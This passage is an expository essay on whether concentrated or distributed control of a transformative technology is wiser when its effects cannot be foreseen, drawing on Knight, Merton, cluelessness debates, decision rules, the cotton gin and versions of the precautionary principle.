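# Concentrated or distributed control of a transformative technology whose effects cannot be foreseen

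## Control, concentration and effects that cannot be foreseen

A transformative technology changes how a whole society lives, produces or governs itself as it spreads. Printing, the steam engine and synthetic fertiliser are examples, and many people expect artificial intelligence to become one. Sometimes a single ruler, firm or agency has decided whether and how people could develop and use such a technology, and sometimes thousands of inventors, sellers and users have each decided for themselves. In neither case could anyone foresee all the effects. Economists, political theorists and historians of technology have long disagreed about which arrangement is more likely to turn out well.

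Imagine a leader in 1912 who has sole control of the Haber-Bosch process, which makes ammonia, and from it fertiliser, out of nitrogen in the air. The leader correctly expects the process to increase the supply of food. Bocconi University's *Is Technology our Enemy?*, an essay by the economic historian Joel Mokyr, attributes to it half the nutrients that the world's crops supplied in 2000, and 40 per cent of proteins. The leader also knows that any process so new will have side effects that nobody has thought of. One of them was nitrogen pollution, which feeds huge algal blooms and leaves "dead zones" in coastal waters, and which nobody suspected until much later. The leader cannot weigh that pollution against the extra food without knowing that it might occur, but can ask what kind of ignorance this is and whether one person should be making the decision at all.

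### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, used "risk" only for cases in which people know the distribution of outcomes in a group of similar cases, by calculation or from past statistics. A fire insurer bears risk because it knows roughly how many houses will burn, though not which ones. Knight used "uncertainty" for cases where no such group exists because the situation is close to unique. A manufacturer who builds a factory for a product that nobody has yet bought knows that it may or may not sell, but has no sound basis for estimating the odds.

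Knight made less of this distinction than many who later borrowed it. He held that someone facing a single isolated decision turns a hunch into rough odds and acts on them, so whether the odds can be measured hardly affects what they do. The distinction matters when someone can pool many cases, because the errors then partly cancel. Knight thought sensible people treat a decision as one of many, except when it stakes their whole fortune or life. A transformative technology comes close to that exception, because a society that adopts it everywhere at once has no other cases to average with the result.

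Knight also mentioned, almost in passing, events so revolutionary that failing to foresee them hardly counts as an error of judgment. Later writers call this condition ignorance: some of the outcomes have not occurred to anyone. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* (2001), the concluding chapter of a study of environmental and health hazards since 1896, takes chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as a leading example. These chemicals were inert in ordinary conditions and less hazardous than the substances they replaced. Until 1974, when scientists proposed a mechanism by which such chemicals could deplete the ozone layer, people had not underestimated the odds of an ozone hole; they had not conceived of one. An assessor in 1950 could have scored every listed hazard correctly and still missed the one that mattered. (Surprises can be welcome too, as the agency notes.)

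The agency distinguishes "institutional" ignorance, where somebody in society has the relevant knowledge but the people deciding do not, from "societal" ignorance, where nobody has it. The distinction matters for control because giving the decision to different people may overcome institutional ignorance, but only research or experience can overcome societal ignorance.

Most large technologies involve a mixture of measurable and unmeasurable effects. The Bocconi University essay puts climate change near the measurable end, since experts can estimate a range of effects and their likelihoods. It puts artificial intelligence and mRNA medicine at the other end, because there is not yet a body of science for calculating their possible effects.

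An effect can also be foreseen but unintended. In *Better anticipating unintended consequences*, Andrews gives the example of a doctor who prescribes a painkiller that causes drowsiness and warns the patient not to drive. The drowsiness is unwanted but expected, whereas the hard cases are effects that nobody expects.

*The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), by the sociologist Robert K. Merton, is still the usual starting point for explaining why actions have so many unforeseen effects. Merton named five causes. People lack knowledge, often reasonably, because finding out takes time and effort they need elsewhere. They make mistakes, typically by assuming that what worked last time will work again. They may want the immediate result too much to consider later effects, which he called the "imperious immediacy of interest". They may act because their basic values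 demand it, without considering the consequences. Merton's example was the Protestant ethic of work and thrift, which produced wealth that then weakened the ethic. Finally, a public prediction can change the behaviour it describes. Marx's forecast of growing misery among workers, for example, helped to spur the labour movement, which made the forecast less accurate.

Merton gave examples of each cause of unforeseen effects but did not measure how often each one operates. His list still shows that a lack of information is not the only cause. More research would help with the first two causes, but haste or conviction can mislead even a very well-informed leader.

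### What there is to control

Someone can control research into a technology, its release, or its later use without controlling the others. For example, a government can fund the research and lose track of the product, while a regulator can keep a drug off the market without any say over the laboratory. Andrews describes precautionary policy as asking whether to release an innovation at all, whereas ordinary risk management asks how far and under what conditions people may use it. Some critics reply that the two differ little, since both rest on the same assessments. The timing still matters for unforeseen effects, because conditions on use can only address harms that someone has already noticed or imagined.

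Control at each of these stages involves two powers. The power to proceed is the ability to develop or release the technology without anyone else's consent, and the power to stop is the ability to prevent others from doing so. People often use "control" to mean both. An absolute ruler does have both, but elsewhere someone can have one without the other.

The sociologist James Coleman worked this out for voting bodies. Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, measured separately a member's power to initiate action and to prevent it, and the power of the whole body to act. Leech (2002), in *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices to Inform the Choice of Voting*, restates the measures as follows. With n members each voting yes or no there are 2ⁿ possible votes, and w of them lead to action. Let h be the number of votes in which a given member's yes tips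 the result. Then:

- the body's power to act is w / 2ⁿ;
- the member's power to prevent action is h / w;
- the member's power to initiate action is h / (2ⁿ − w).

For a body of five, the formulas give these values.

| Rule for going ahead | Body's power to act | Member's power to initiate | Member's power to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one member suffices | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Simple majority | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
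| Majority that must include one veto holder (figures for that member) | 0.34 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| All five must agree | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| One member dictates (figures for that member) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A score of 1 for initiating means full power to proceed, and a score of 1 for preventing means full power to stop. The top row is the fire alarm, which anybody can pull and nobody can keep the others from pulling. The fourth row is the exact reverse: any member can stop the action, and nobody can start it alone. The veto holder in the third row can block everything but needs two colleagues to get anything done. Leech gives the example of the United States, which has such a veto over certain important decisions of the International Monetary Fund. The scores treat every possible vote as equally likely, which is not true of any real committee, so they show what a rule permits and do not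 predict behaviour.

Coleman's other example is closer to technology. Several farmers own land along a stream, and any one of them can pollute it. Stopping the pollution is a separate action that would probably take a majority vote. Each farmer therefore has the power to proceed, but they hold the power to stop only jointly, and only if they can organise themselves to use it.

The same asymmetry appears in the economics of property. Heller, a legal scholar, wondered why Moscow storefronts stood empty while the street kiosks in front of them were full of goods. He contrasted a commons with an anticommons. In a commons, many people may use a resource and none may exclude the others, so they tend to overuse it. In an anticommons, many people may each exclude the others, so the resource can lie idle.

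Buchanan and Yoon (2000), in *Symmetric Tragedies*, modelled the contrast with a village car park whose value to each driver falls steadily as it fills. A sole owner trying to earn the most from it admits half the number of cars at which parking there would lose all its advantage. If five people can each bring in cars, use rises to five-sixths of that number. If five people instead issue permits and every driver needs one from each of them, use falls to one-sixth. In both cases the total value drops to 56 per cent of the sole owner's. The two losses are exactly equal only if value falls in a straight line, but the more important result is that activity increases when more people have the power to proceed and decreases when more people have the power to stop it.

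The sole owner succeeds in this model because the owner knows exactly what each extra car costs and collects the whole value of the car park. Without that knowledge, as in the case of 1912, the model does not show who should decide. The owner's success is therefore not evidence that a single controller is best for a transformative technology.

### Concentration and caution are separate choices

Control of a technology is concentrated when few independent decision-makers determine whether and how it goes ahead, with a single decision-maker as the extreme, and distributed when many do. Measuring this takes two counts, one of those who can let the technology proceed and one of those who can stop it. A member of a body counts separately if that member can approve or block the technology alone. A parliament that decides by majority therefore counts as one decision-maker, however many seats it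 has. Independence matters as much as number, because ten firms that all rely on the same safety test are making something closer to one judgment than ten.

The number of separate decisions also depends on where one draws the boundary. Andrews mentions the Amish, whose communities deliberate before they allow members to adopt a new technology. Each community makes one decision for all its members, so there are many separate decisions across the country.

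A second question is how cautious a policy is. A cautious policy holds a technology back, or restricts its use, until there is good reason to think it safe. A permissive policy lets the technology go ahead until somebody shows harm. Both kinds of policy occur under concentrated control and under distributed control.

| | Cautious policy | Permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated control | An Amish community deliberates first, then decides for all its members | Facebook alone decides to put the Newsfeed in front of its users |
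| Distributed control | Doctors each decide whom to give a drowsiness-inducing painkiller, and each warns the patient not to drive | Farmers along a stream each discharge waste into it as they please |

Disputes about technology often confuse how cautious to be with who should have control. People who want more care ask for a central authority as though it were bound to be careful, and people who distrust central authority sometimes defend a fast release as though distributed control could not be slow. The structure of control does make some policies easier to maintain. If any single actor can proceed, one permissive actor is enough to undo the caution of the rest, whereas if everyone holds a veto, one cautious actor can stop the others. But an argument for caution supports concentrated control only if there is also reason to expect the controller to be cautious. The leader of 1912 answered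 to nobody and was free to be as reckless as the farmers.

### Three meanings of "more good than harm"

The claim that one arrangement is more likely to produce benefits than another can mean that its average result is better. It can also refer to the spread of outcomes (how far results can lie above or below that average) or to a smaller chance of irrecoverable loss (harm after which society can never regain its earlier position).

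Knight observed that it is better for two men to lose one eye each than for one man to lose both, even though the number of eyes lost is the same. His example is about how a loss is divided among people, whereas the spread of outcomes is about the different ways the future could go. In both cases, a total or an average can hide what matters most.

Suppose a technology is equally likely to bring a gain of 100 or a loss of L. The average result is ½ × 100 − ½ × L, or 50 − L/2, which is above zero as long as L is less than 100. The two outcomes lie 100 + L apart, so a larger L both lowers the average and widens the spread.

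The example treats ignorance as though it were risk, using probabilities of one half to make the arithmetic possible. "Good" and "bad" each cover many effects that nobody has listed, and a person in real ignorance has no statistics from which to derive a half or any other figure.

Now let L be 60, and compare three arrangements. In the first, nobody proceeds. In the second, a single controller introduces one version of the technology everywhere. In the third, ten controllers each introduce a different version in a tenth of the society, with a tenth of the gain or loss at stake in each, and the versions succeed or fail independently. Suppose also that each version has a further 1 in 100 chance of causing an irrecoverable loss that affects everybody. The first two columns of figures leave that loss out. Spread is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a result from the average.

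| Arrangement | Average result | Spread | Chance of irrecoverable loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody proceeds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One version everywhere | 20 | 80 | 1% |
| Ten versions, a tenth of society each | 20 | 25 | 9.6% |

One controller and ten produce the same average outcome, which is better than making no change. Ten are preferable for avoiding a bad year across the whole society, since good and bad versions largely offset each other. But anyone who most fears the irrecoverable loss will prefer one controller, because ten versions create ten chances of causing it. Having ten controllers also makes the full gain of 100 much less likely, with one chance in 1,024 compared with an even chance under a single controller.

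Whether one controller or ten carries the greater risk of irrecoverable loss depends on how far the harm spreads. If each version could ruin only the tenth of society that adopted it, the single controller would still have a one per cent chance of ruining everyone, while the ten could do so only if all ten versions failed in that way at once. Bocconi University's essay similarly distinguishes leaded petrol and asbestos, whose damage was local enough for single countries to deal with, from CFCs, whose damage was planetary. In 1912 the leader would not have known whether fertiliser's damage would be local or planetary.

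## What follows from not knowing whether effects will be good or bad

Unforeseen effects almost never add up to nothing. The simplest advice to the leader of 1912 is still to ignore them and decide on the extra food alone, on the assumption that unknown benefits are as likely as unknown harms and so cancel out. Unforeseen effects may deserve no weight when someone decides beforehand, but only under a condition that large technologies seldom meet.

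### Whether unforeseen effects cancel out

The philosopher James Lenman gave the problem its best-known form in 2000, in an attack on consequentialism, the view that only results make an act right or wrong. Shiller quotes Lenman's central example in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*. Around 100 BC, a bandit destroys a village in what is now southern Germany but spares a pregnant woman on a whim. She is an ancestor of Adolf Hitler. The bandit could not have known that Hitler would never have been born if he had killed her.

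MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009) break the argument into steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. An action that changes who is born usually has vast consequences that nobody can trace.
2. Many of the weightiest actions change who is born, and many trivial ones lead to actions that do.
3. So the consequences that anyone can foresee are a drop in the ocean of the actual ones.
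4. Consequentialists hold that the right act is the one with the best actual consequences.
5. If they are right, people can hardly ever tell whether an act is right, and cannot even tell whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust.
6. He plainly did act wrongly, so consequentialism is false.

Even people who reject consequentialism have to give results some weight, so steps 1 to 3 alone are a problem for anyone choosing a technology. A fertiliser that feeds millions, for example, changes who survives, who meets whom and who is born.

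The philosophers G. E. Moore and J. J. C. Smart suggested that an act's effects fade with time, which Smart compared to ripples on a pond. Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, replies with the example of helping an old woman across the road. Helping her delays other people's journeys by a few seconds, some of them conceive a different child as a result, and the act's effects then include everything that child does.

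The effects also do not cancel out just because there are many of them. Suppose each effect is independently worth +1 or −1, with equal odds. As Greaves points out, the total then behaves like a random walk, whose average distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of steps. That distance is about 8 after 100 effects and about 80 after 10,000. If an act has a known benefit of 10 and 10,000 unforeseen effects, the overall result will be negative about 46% of the time, so judging the act by its known benefit is little better than tossing a coin.

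Shiller defends the idea that effects fade, assuming that history contains genuine chance. Putting the three of diamonds on top of a deck makes no difference to which card comes up after a fair shuffle. Similarly, centuries of chance events may have left the probability of a tyrant like Hitler much the same whether or not the bandit spared the woman. But Shiller's claim covers routine acts, and it assumes that they leave open something like a random sample of the possible futures. Nitrogen fertiliser consistently tends to increase both food production and the nitrogen in water, and there is no reason to expect chance events to cancel that tendency.

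### The principle of indifference

Unforeseeable effects may be irrelevant to a decision even if they add up to a large total. Greaves observes that for every story in which helping an old woman leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an exactly parallel story in which walking past her does. With no reason to favour either story, one should give them equal odds. Each pair then adds zero to the difference in expected value (the average result, weighted by probability) between helping and walking past, so only the foreseeable effects remain. These keep their full importance because, according to MIT OpenCourseWare, a human life does not become less valuable when other lives are also at stake.

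This reasoning relies on the principle of indifference, that you should treat possibilities as equally likely if your evidence favours none of them. Lenman and many philosophers of probability reject the principle because it can give contradictory answers. Greaves imagines someone about to take a book from a shelf, when all you know is that each cover has a single colour. The chance that the book is red is one half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but one fifth if they are red, blue, green, yellow and black.

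The same problem affects the earlier example of a technology that is equally likely to bring a gain of 100 or a loss of L. If L is equally likely to be any size between 3 and 300, it averages 151.5, and the technology's average result is −26. But one could just as well treat equal proportional steps as equally likely, so that a loss between 3 and 30 has the same odds as one between 30 and 300. L then averages about 64, and the average result is +18. Both assumptions are meant to express the same ignorance about L, but they lead to opposite advice.

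Greaves grants that the unrestricted principle is false but denies that this discredits every use of it. Almost anyone who knows only that a coin has two sides would give each side even odds, and the statistics of medical trials need similar starting assumptions. Mason (2004), in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference*, thinks that nobody can defend the principle independently but that practical reasoning requires it. Greaves's restricted version is convincing for exact mirror images, such as the two stories about the dictator, but it does not help with L, because we have no reason to treat any one scale for measuring the loss as the right one.

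### When the reasons on each side differ

Greaves calls the old woman's case simple cluelessness. Cluelessness is complex when there are some reasons to think one option's unforeseeable effects would tend to be much better, some reasons to think the other's would, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. Her main example is a charity that prevents malaria by handing out bed nets. Saving children may enlarge the population, or parents may respond by having fewer children, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population is good and that it is bad. These arguments are not symmetrical, so indifference does not apply. Greaves sees the same structure in any large policy decision, such as whether to go to war.

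The leader of 1912 is also in this position. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, reviews evidence about population that applies almost directly to a process for feeding more people. Larger populations have historically been associated with more technical innovation, but population growth also puts wild species under strain. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* replies to Greaves by disputing her distinction between simple and complex cases. If the reply is right, cluelessness is a wider problem than she believes. The dispute changes little for technologies, which are hard cases on either view.

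Mogensen used complex cluelessness to argue about what a rational person may choose. He compares the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which spends about $7,500 on granting a sick child's wish, with the Against Malaria Foundation, which on one estimate saves a young child's life for about $4,500. Someone who wants only to do the most good should surely prefer the nets. Mogensen's argument against this has five steps:

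1. Almost all the difference in expected value between two options lies in their long-run effects. Even a minute change in the chance of human extinction could outweigh the lives saved now.
2. The evidence about those effects is too thin and mixed to support one exact set of probabilities, so a reasonable person works with many.
3. Such a person should prefer one option only if it has the higher expected value on every one of those sets (the "maximality rule").
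4. On at least one reasonable set, granting the wish does more good than the nets.
5. So the person need not prefer the nets, and need not prefer the wish either. Both choices are permissible.

L could be anywhere from 3 to 300, and there is no agreed way to weight the values in that range, so the average result of the technology could be anywhere from +48.5 to −100. Under the maximality rule, the leader may therefore either proceed or refuse.

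Mogensen admits that he cannot prove step 4, which he bases largely on intuition. He also does not insist on the maximality rule, saying only that he knows of no better rule overall, and he is inclined to believe that the usual rankings of charities are correct. The rule also has an awkward result, which he takes from the philosopher Adam Elga. One bet pays $15 if some claim is false and costs $10 if it is true, and another bet does the reverse. Accepting both guarantees a $5 gain. But under the rule, someone whose estimates of the claim's probability range from below 40 per cent to above 60 per cent may refuse each bet in turn. Similarly, a leader who refused every technology with unclear effects might miss a nearly certain gain from the whole series.

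This uncertainty does not favour caution, because refusing a technology also changes who is born and what they do, and the distant effects of refusal are just as hard to trace. Greaves adds that people face the same kind of uncertainty when they choose a job or a degree course, and most of them choose without becoming paralysed.

### Three rules that give an answer

Other decision rules lead to more definite recommendations. Suppose the leader knows only that L lies between 3 and some upper limit, and that holding back would change nothing, with a result of 0.

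To use expected value, the leader needs probabilities, here one half for a good outcome and equal odds for every size of L in the range. Under maximin, the leader ignores the odds and chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Under minimax regret, the leader compares each option with what would have been best in hindsight and chooses the one with the smaller maximum shortfall. The leader could miss a gain of 100 by holding back, or proceed and suffer a loss that holding back would have avoided.

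| Upper limit on L | Expected value of proceeding | Worst outcome of proceeding | Largest regret from proceeding, and from holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | +34: proceed | −60: hold back | 60 and 100: proceed |
| 150 | +12: proceed | −150: hold back | 150 and 100: hold back |
| 300 | −26: hold back | −300: hold back | 300 and 100: hold back |

The three rules agree only when the possible loss is large, and even then a different assumption about probabilities can end the agreement. If the leader treats proportional steps as equally likely, the expected value in the last row becomes +18, which favors proceeding.

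Maximin looks cautious here because the example makes holding back safe. The real leader could not hold back safely, since a growing population might go hungry without fertiliser. If holding back could lead to a loss of up to 200, a leader using maximin would proceed in the first two rows. Mogensen discusses a milder relative of maximin, in which people use the probabilities they have and choose the option whose lowest reasonable estimate of expected value is highest. With a limit of 60, the lowest estimate for proceeding is still +20, so the leader would proceed. He objects that the rule requires people to act as though the most pessimistic estimate were correct, when rationality at most permits this.

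Minimax regret treats a missed gain as equal to a loss of the same size, which many people would dispute. The advice can also change when somebody adds an option that nobody would choose. If the middle row also included a crash programme that would gain 200 if things went well and lose 500 if they went badly, holding back could mean missing a gain of 200, while proceeding could fall short of the best option by at most 150. Under minimax regret, the leader should then proceed instead of holding back.

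Every one of these calculations needs a range for L, and somebody in real ignorance has to invent it.

### The cotton gin

The makers of the cotton gin had little reason to include its largest effect in any such range. The gin separates cotton fibre from its seeds, which had been slow work by hand. Eli Whitney patented his version in 1794. PBS's *Growth and Entrenchment of Slavery* quotes his claim that, with horses or water driving it, two people could clean as much cotton in a day as a hundred could without it. His aim seems to have been commercial. According to the National Archives' *Eli Whitney's Patent for the Cotton Gin*, he learned that Southern planters were eager to make cotton growing profitable, and he knew he could apply to patent a machine that did so.

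The cotton gin saved labour in cleaning cotton but greatly increased the demand for forced labour to grow and pick it. Cheaper cleaning made every acre of cotton more valuable, so planters wanted more land and more enslaved people, as the National Archives recount, and the larger plantations imposed a more relentless routine.

Between the first federal census, in 1790, and the census of 1810, the number of enslaved people counted rose 71 per cent, from 697,624 to 1,191,362, according to Prologue Magazine. By 1850 there were 3.2 million, of whom 1.8 million were producing cotton, according to Lumen Learning's *The Cotton Revolution*. NC Anchor's *Eli Whitney and Cotton Gin* reports that the number of slave states rose from six in 1790 to fifteen in 1860.

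These totals cannot show how much of the growth the gin caused. There was no federal census before 1790 from which to calculate an earlier growth rate, and the enslaved population would have grown somewhat without the gin. It grew by about 2.7 per cent a year up to 1810 and by about 2.5 per cent a year from then to 1850, so growth did not speed up later either. The change in enslaved people's work is better evidence of the gin's effect. Americans grew almost no cotton in 1787, and by 1850 more than half of all enslaved people were producing it.

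The National Archives call the growth of slavery the cotton gin's most significant effect, and many accounts agree. Commonplace's *How Eli Whitney Single-Handedly Started the Civil War . . . and Why That's Not True* accepts the gin as a necessary cause of the war but not a sufficient one. Bisno (2026), in *Re-Evaluating the Cotton Gin in the Antebellum US South*, says historians readily mention the gin's part in starting the cotton boom, but very few have seriously studied the machine itself. It is reasonable to conclude that the gin made a huge expansion of slavery profitable, but not that it caused a definite share of the increase.

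NC Anchor holds that Whitney could not have foreseen the harm his cotton gin would cause, but he may have been able to foresee some of it. He knew that planters wanted to profit from cotton, and he could see that enslaved people grew it for them.

As for control, Whitney's patent gave him the power to stop other makers only on paper. Pirated gins were in use before he received it, and he and his partner eventually agreed to license theirs at a reasonable price. Had the patent held, he would still have wanted to sell gins. A forum post, *"Cotton Gin" AI Risk*, which offers the machine as a warning about artificial intelligence, puts the harm down to the growing of more cotton and concludes that it would have occurred however centralised control had been. That goes a little too far. A sole controller who foresaw the result and cared about it could have withheld the machine, but Whitney had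 given no sign of doing either. (The post also describes him as trying to reduce enslaved labour, which does not fit the National Archives' account of his motives.)

### What could tip the balance

Not knowing whether effects will be good or bad gives no reason by itself to prefer caution or haste, or concentrated or distributed control. If unforeseen gains and losses are equally large, lasting and likely, they don't change the average result of any option. Anyone who argues for caution, or for a particular distribution of control, has to show that the gains and losses differ in size, duration or likelihood.

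Possible gains and losses may not balance, because losses may be larger or last longer. A gain of 5 a year for 20 years totals 100, while a permanent loss of 5 a year eventually passes 100 and keeps growing. Much of the argument for precautionary principles rests on cases like this. But benefits can also last, as with the Haber-Bosch process, which much of the world's food still depends on.

The record of past technologies may also give better odds than one half. Burch-Brown (2014), in *Clues for Consequentialists*, argues against Lenman that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, and that there are good statistical reasons to follow them. If four in five comparable technologies had turned out well, proceeding would have a positive average result for any L below 400, not just below 100. These odds depend heavily on which technologies count as comparable and on who judges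 the results, since mill owners and the people forced to pick the cotton would have judged the cotton gin very differently. The record also cannot include a technology that killed everyone who could have recorded it.

Finally, some errors are easier to correct than others. If people could withdraw a harmful technology after suffering a fifth of the damage, then with L at 300 they would lose only 60, and the average result of proceeding would rise from −100 to +20.

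None of these asymmetries settles who should decide. A long run of beneficial technologies would be a reason to let the next one proceed. It would be a reason to give one party control only if technologies controlled by one party had turned out better than those controlled by many.

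## The argument that ignorance calls for precaution

A precautionary principle is a rule for acting against a possible harm before anyone has proved it is real. The case for such rules begins with the possibility that a new technology's unknown losses will outweigh or outlast its gains. Governments and philosophers have proposed many versions, which differ in how much evidence of danger they require and in what people must then do.

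### Versions of the principle

The mildest well-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration*, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under Principle 15, governments facing threats of serious or irreversible damage may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment. A government can still comply without acting if it thinks the measures are too expensive.

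*Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) quotes a stronger statement that scientists, officials, lawyers and activists issued in 1998 after a meeting at Wingspread in Wisconsin. It covers any threat of harm to health or the environment, not just serious or irreversible damage, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Even stronger versions would prohibit an activity that might cause substantial harm unless its supporters could show that it presented no appreciable risk. The leader of 1912 could never have met that standard, because nobody can show that effects they have not thought of are harmless.

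In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that when forecasts conflict, people should give more weight to the prophecy of doom than to the prophecy of bliss. Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, notes that scholars generally regard the book as the theoretical foundation of the precautionary principle, although Jonas never used the term. Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith* quotes his defence of people who raise the alarm: "The prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming". He thought it unjust to mock them afterwards if the disaster did not happen. Merton's point that public predictions can change behaviour applies here, and it makes Jonas's rule hard to test, because a warning that worked can look the same in hindsight as one that nobody needed.

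In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a narrower "Core Precautionary Principle". He recommended judging options by their worst outcomes, as maximin does, but only under certain conditions, most of which he took from John Rawls:

- the decision-makers have no reliable odds, or good reason to discount the odds they have;
- they care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees;
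- the other options could lead to outcomes they cannot accept;
- the threats they consider are realistic.

A country with plenty of food might meet these conditions when it considers a new fertiliser, but a country with a growing, hungry population does not, because it cares a great deal about the extra food and has no guarantee of a tolerable outcome if it holds back. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes Gardiner's claim that his principle matches people's intuitions about the central cases. It instead offers several precautionary practices from navigation and denies that anyone can rank such practices as weaker or stronger. The warning about rankings is fair, since Jonas's rule is about weighing forecasts and Gardiner's is about choosing between options, but it is not a reason to abandon Gardiner's conditions as a test of when maximin makes sense.

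Another philosopher, Daniel Steel, added a requirement of proportionality, which has two parts. Consistency means that the principle cannot justify a precaution that it would also rule out under the same standards of evidence and harm. Efficiency means that people should choose the least costly of the remaining precautions.

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) propose the most severe remedy but apply it to the fewest cases. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, they argue for blocking an action, whatever its benefits, unless scientists are nearly certain that it is safe. They reserve this rule for harm that could spread through a whole system and end in ruin, meaning irrecoverable loss. Small amounts of nuclear power fall outside the rule because the damage from an accident would stay local. Genetically modified crops fall within it, they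 argue, because the plants can breed with wild relatives and nobody could then separate them. This explains how an effect could spread, but not why it could be ruinous.

### Why a small chance of ruin grows

If each exposure independently carries a chance p of ruin, the chance of surviving n exposures is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance of ruin at some point is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Taleb and colleagues give one in ten thousand as an example of a risk that seems small.

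| Number of exposures | Chance of ruin at some point |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% |
| 50,000 | 99.3% |

Anyone who accepts the first risk because it is small has the same reason to accept the next one, and a society that always reasons this way will almost certainly be ruined eventually. But the total risk approaches certainty only if the individual risks do not shrink quickly. If people learned enough from each exposure to halve the next risk, the total could never exceed 1 in 5,000. The arithmetic is therefore a strong argument against a policy of always accepting such risks, but a much weaker one against a single release.

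Taleb and colleagues also argue that ruin is an infinite loss, because it lasts forever, so even a tiny chance of it outweighs any finite gain. But refusing a technology may also carry some chance of ruin. The same argument would then count against refusal, and nobody could compare the two options because both would be infinitely bad.

It makes more sense to compare the chances of ruin directly, but this does not always favour holding back. Suppose a society has a 1 in 5,000 chance of ruin each year from disease. Introducing a new medical technology would carry a one-off 1 in 100 chance of ruin, but would then halve the yearly chance to 1 in 10,000. Over a century, the chance of ruin is just under 2 per cent with or without the technology. Over a thousand years, it is 18 per cent without the technology and 10 per cent with it.

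A better argument in the same paper is about uncertainty itself. A less certain forecast has a wider spread of possible outcomes, both good and bad, but a better best case does not help a society that has been ruined. Suppose results follow a bell curve with an average of +20, and anything below −100 is ruin. With a standard deviation of 40, the chance of ruin is about 0.13 per cent. With a standard deviation of 60, it is about 2.3 per cent, seventeen times as high, although the average is the same. Ignorance is therefore a reason for caution in itself, as long as some losses are irreversible and holding back is less uncertain than going ahead.

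*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) gives ignorance a smaller role. It argues that worst-case reasoning can come from either a dislike of unknown odds or a policy of giving worse outcomes extra weight even when the odds are known, and it favours the second as the basis for precaution. On this view, someone who wants to avoid ruin should also worry about a known 1 per cent chance of it.

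### Whether precaution forbids everything

Sunstein regards the Rio version as a truism, though a useful one to repeat to people who demand proof before they act. He criticizes the strong version, which calls for strict regulation of any plausible risk, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He argues that the strong version gives no guidance because it forbids every course, including doing nothing.

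Slow approval of medicines, for example, protects patients from badly tested drugs but also keeps good drugs from people who need them. A ban on nuclear power may lead people to burn more coal. When the United States was considering a stricter limit on arsenic in drinking water, the head of its Environmental Protection Agency worried that the cost would close local water systems and that people would then dig wells containing even more arsenic. Sunstein thinks the strong principle seems to give clear guidance only because people overlook some of the risks. They mind a loss more than a missed benefit, for instance, and they assume that nature is harmless.

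Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, replies that placing the burden of proof on firms makes clear that they must research the dangers of their products. This settles who should produce the evidence, but not what to do when the evidence reveals serious dangers on both sides.

Taleb and colleagues call it a fallacy to say that the precautionary principle leads to paralysis. Crossing a road is risky, but one pedestrian's death does not cause everyone else to die. Limiting the principle to harm that spreads and cannot be reversed removes most of Sunstein's examples, including the medicines and the arsenic. But it does not help when both options could cause such harm, as might be true of greatly expanding nuclear power and of burning coal instead.

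Gardiner's conditions avoid paralysis in a different way. If every option could end unacceptably, no option guarantees a tolerable minimum, so the conditions are not met and his principle does not apply. Steel's consistency requirement goes further, because people must test each proposed precaution as well as the technology. Suppose the evidence that coal damages the climate meets their standard. A ban on nuclear power would then fail the test if it led to more coal use, but a ban combined with new wind farms might pass. If nothing passes, the standard is too low, and they must require stronger evidence or graver harm.

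Steel's version therefore survives the objection best, although people still have to decide how much evidence and harm are enough. *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle* (Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar, 2023) reports that critics still find current formulations too vague to guide decisions. Steel's version also works better for uncertainty than for ignorance, because people cannot apply a standard of evidence to a harm that nobody has imagined, such as the ozone hole in 1950.

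For harms of that kind, the useful part of the ruin argument is the question of whether an effect could spread everywhere and stay there. Someone could have answered yes for CFCs in 1950, because they were inert gases that would mix into the whole atmosphere and nobody could collect them after release. Many harmless gases have the same properties, so that answer would not have justified a ban, but it would have been a good reason to release CFCs more slowly and monitor where they went.

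### Late lessons and false alarms

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* follows fourteen hazards from the first warnings to the eventual response. The first clear warning about asbestos, for example, came in 1898. The agency observes that the costs of prevention are usually visible and immediate, while the costs of failing to act are harder to see and come later. But because it studied hazards that had turned out to be real, its cases cannot show how often warnings are mistaken. The editors asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution, but received none they considered suitable.

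Hansen and Tickner looked for such examples in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in the agency's second volume, published in 2013. Through a literature search and interviews with experts, they collected 88 cases that somebody had described as needless regulation. Most came from a few works, including a book by the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, a prominent critic of precaution. For a case to count as a real false alarm, regulators had to have acted, and later evidence had to give "high confidence" (at least 67 per cent) that the suspected risk did not exist. The cases break down as follows.

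| Verdict | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 |
| The risk was real | 28 |
| Regulators took no action | 11 |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 |
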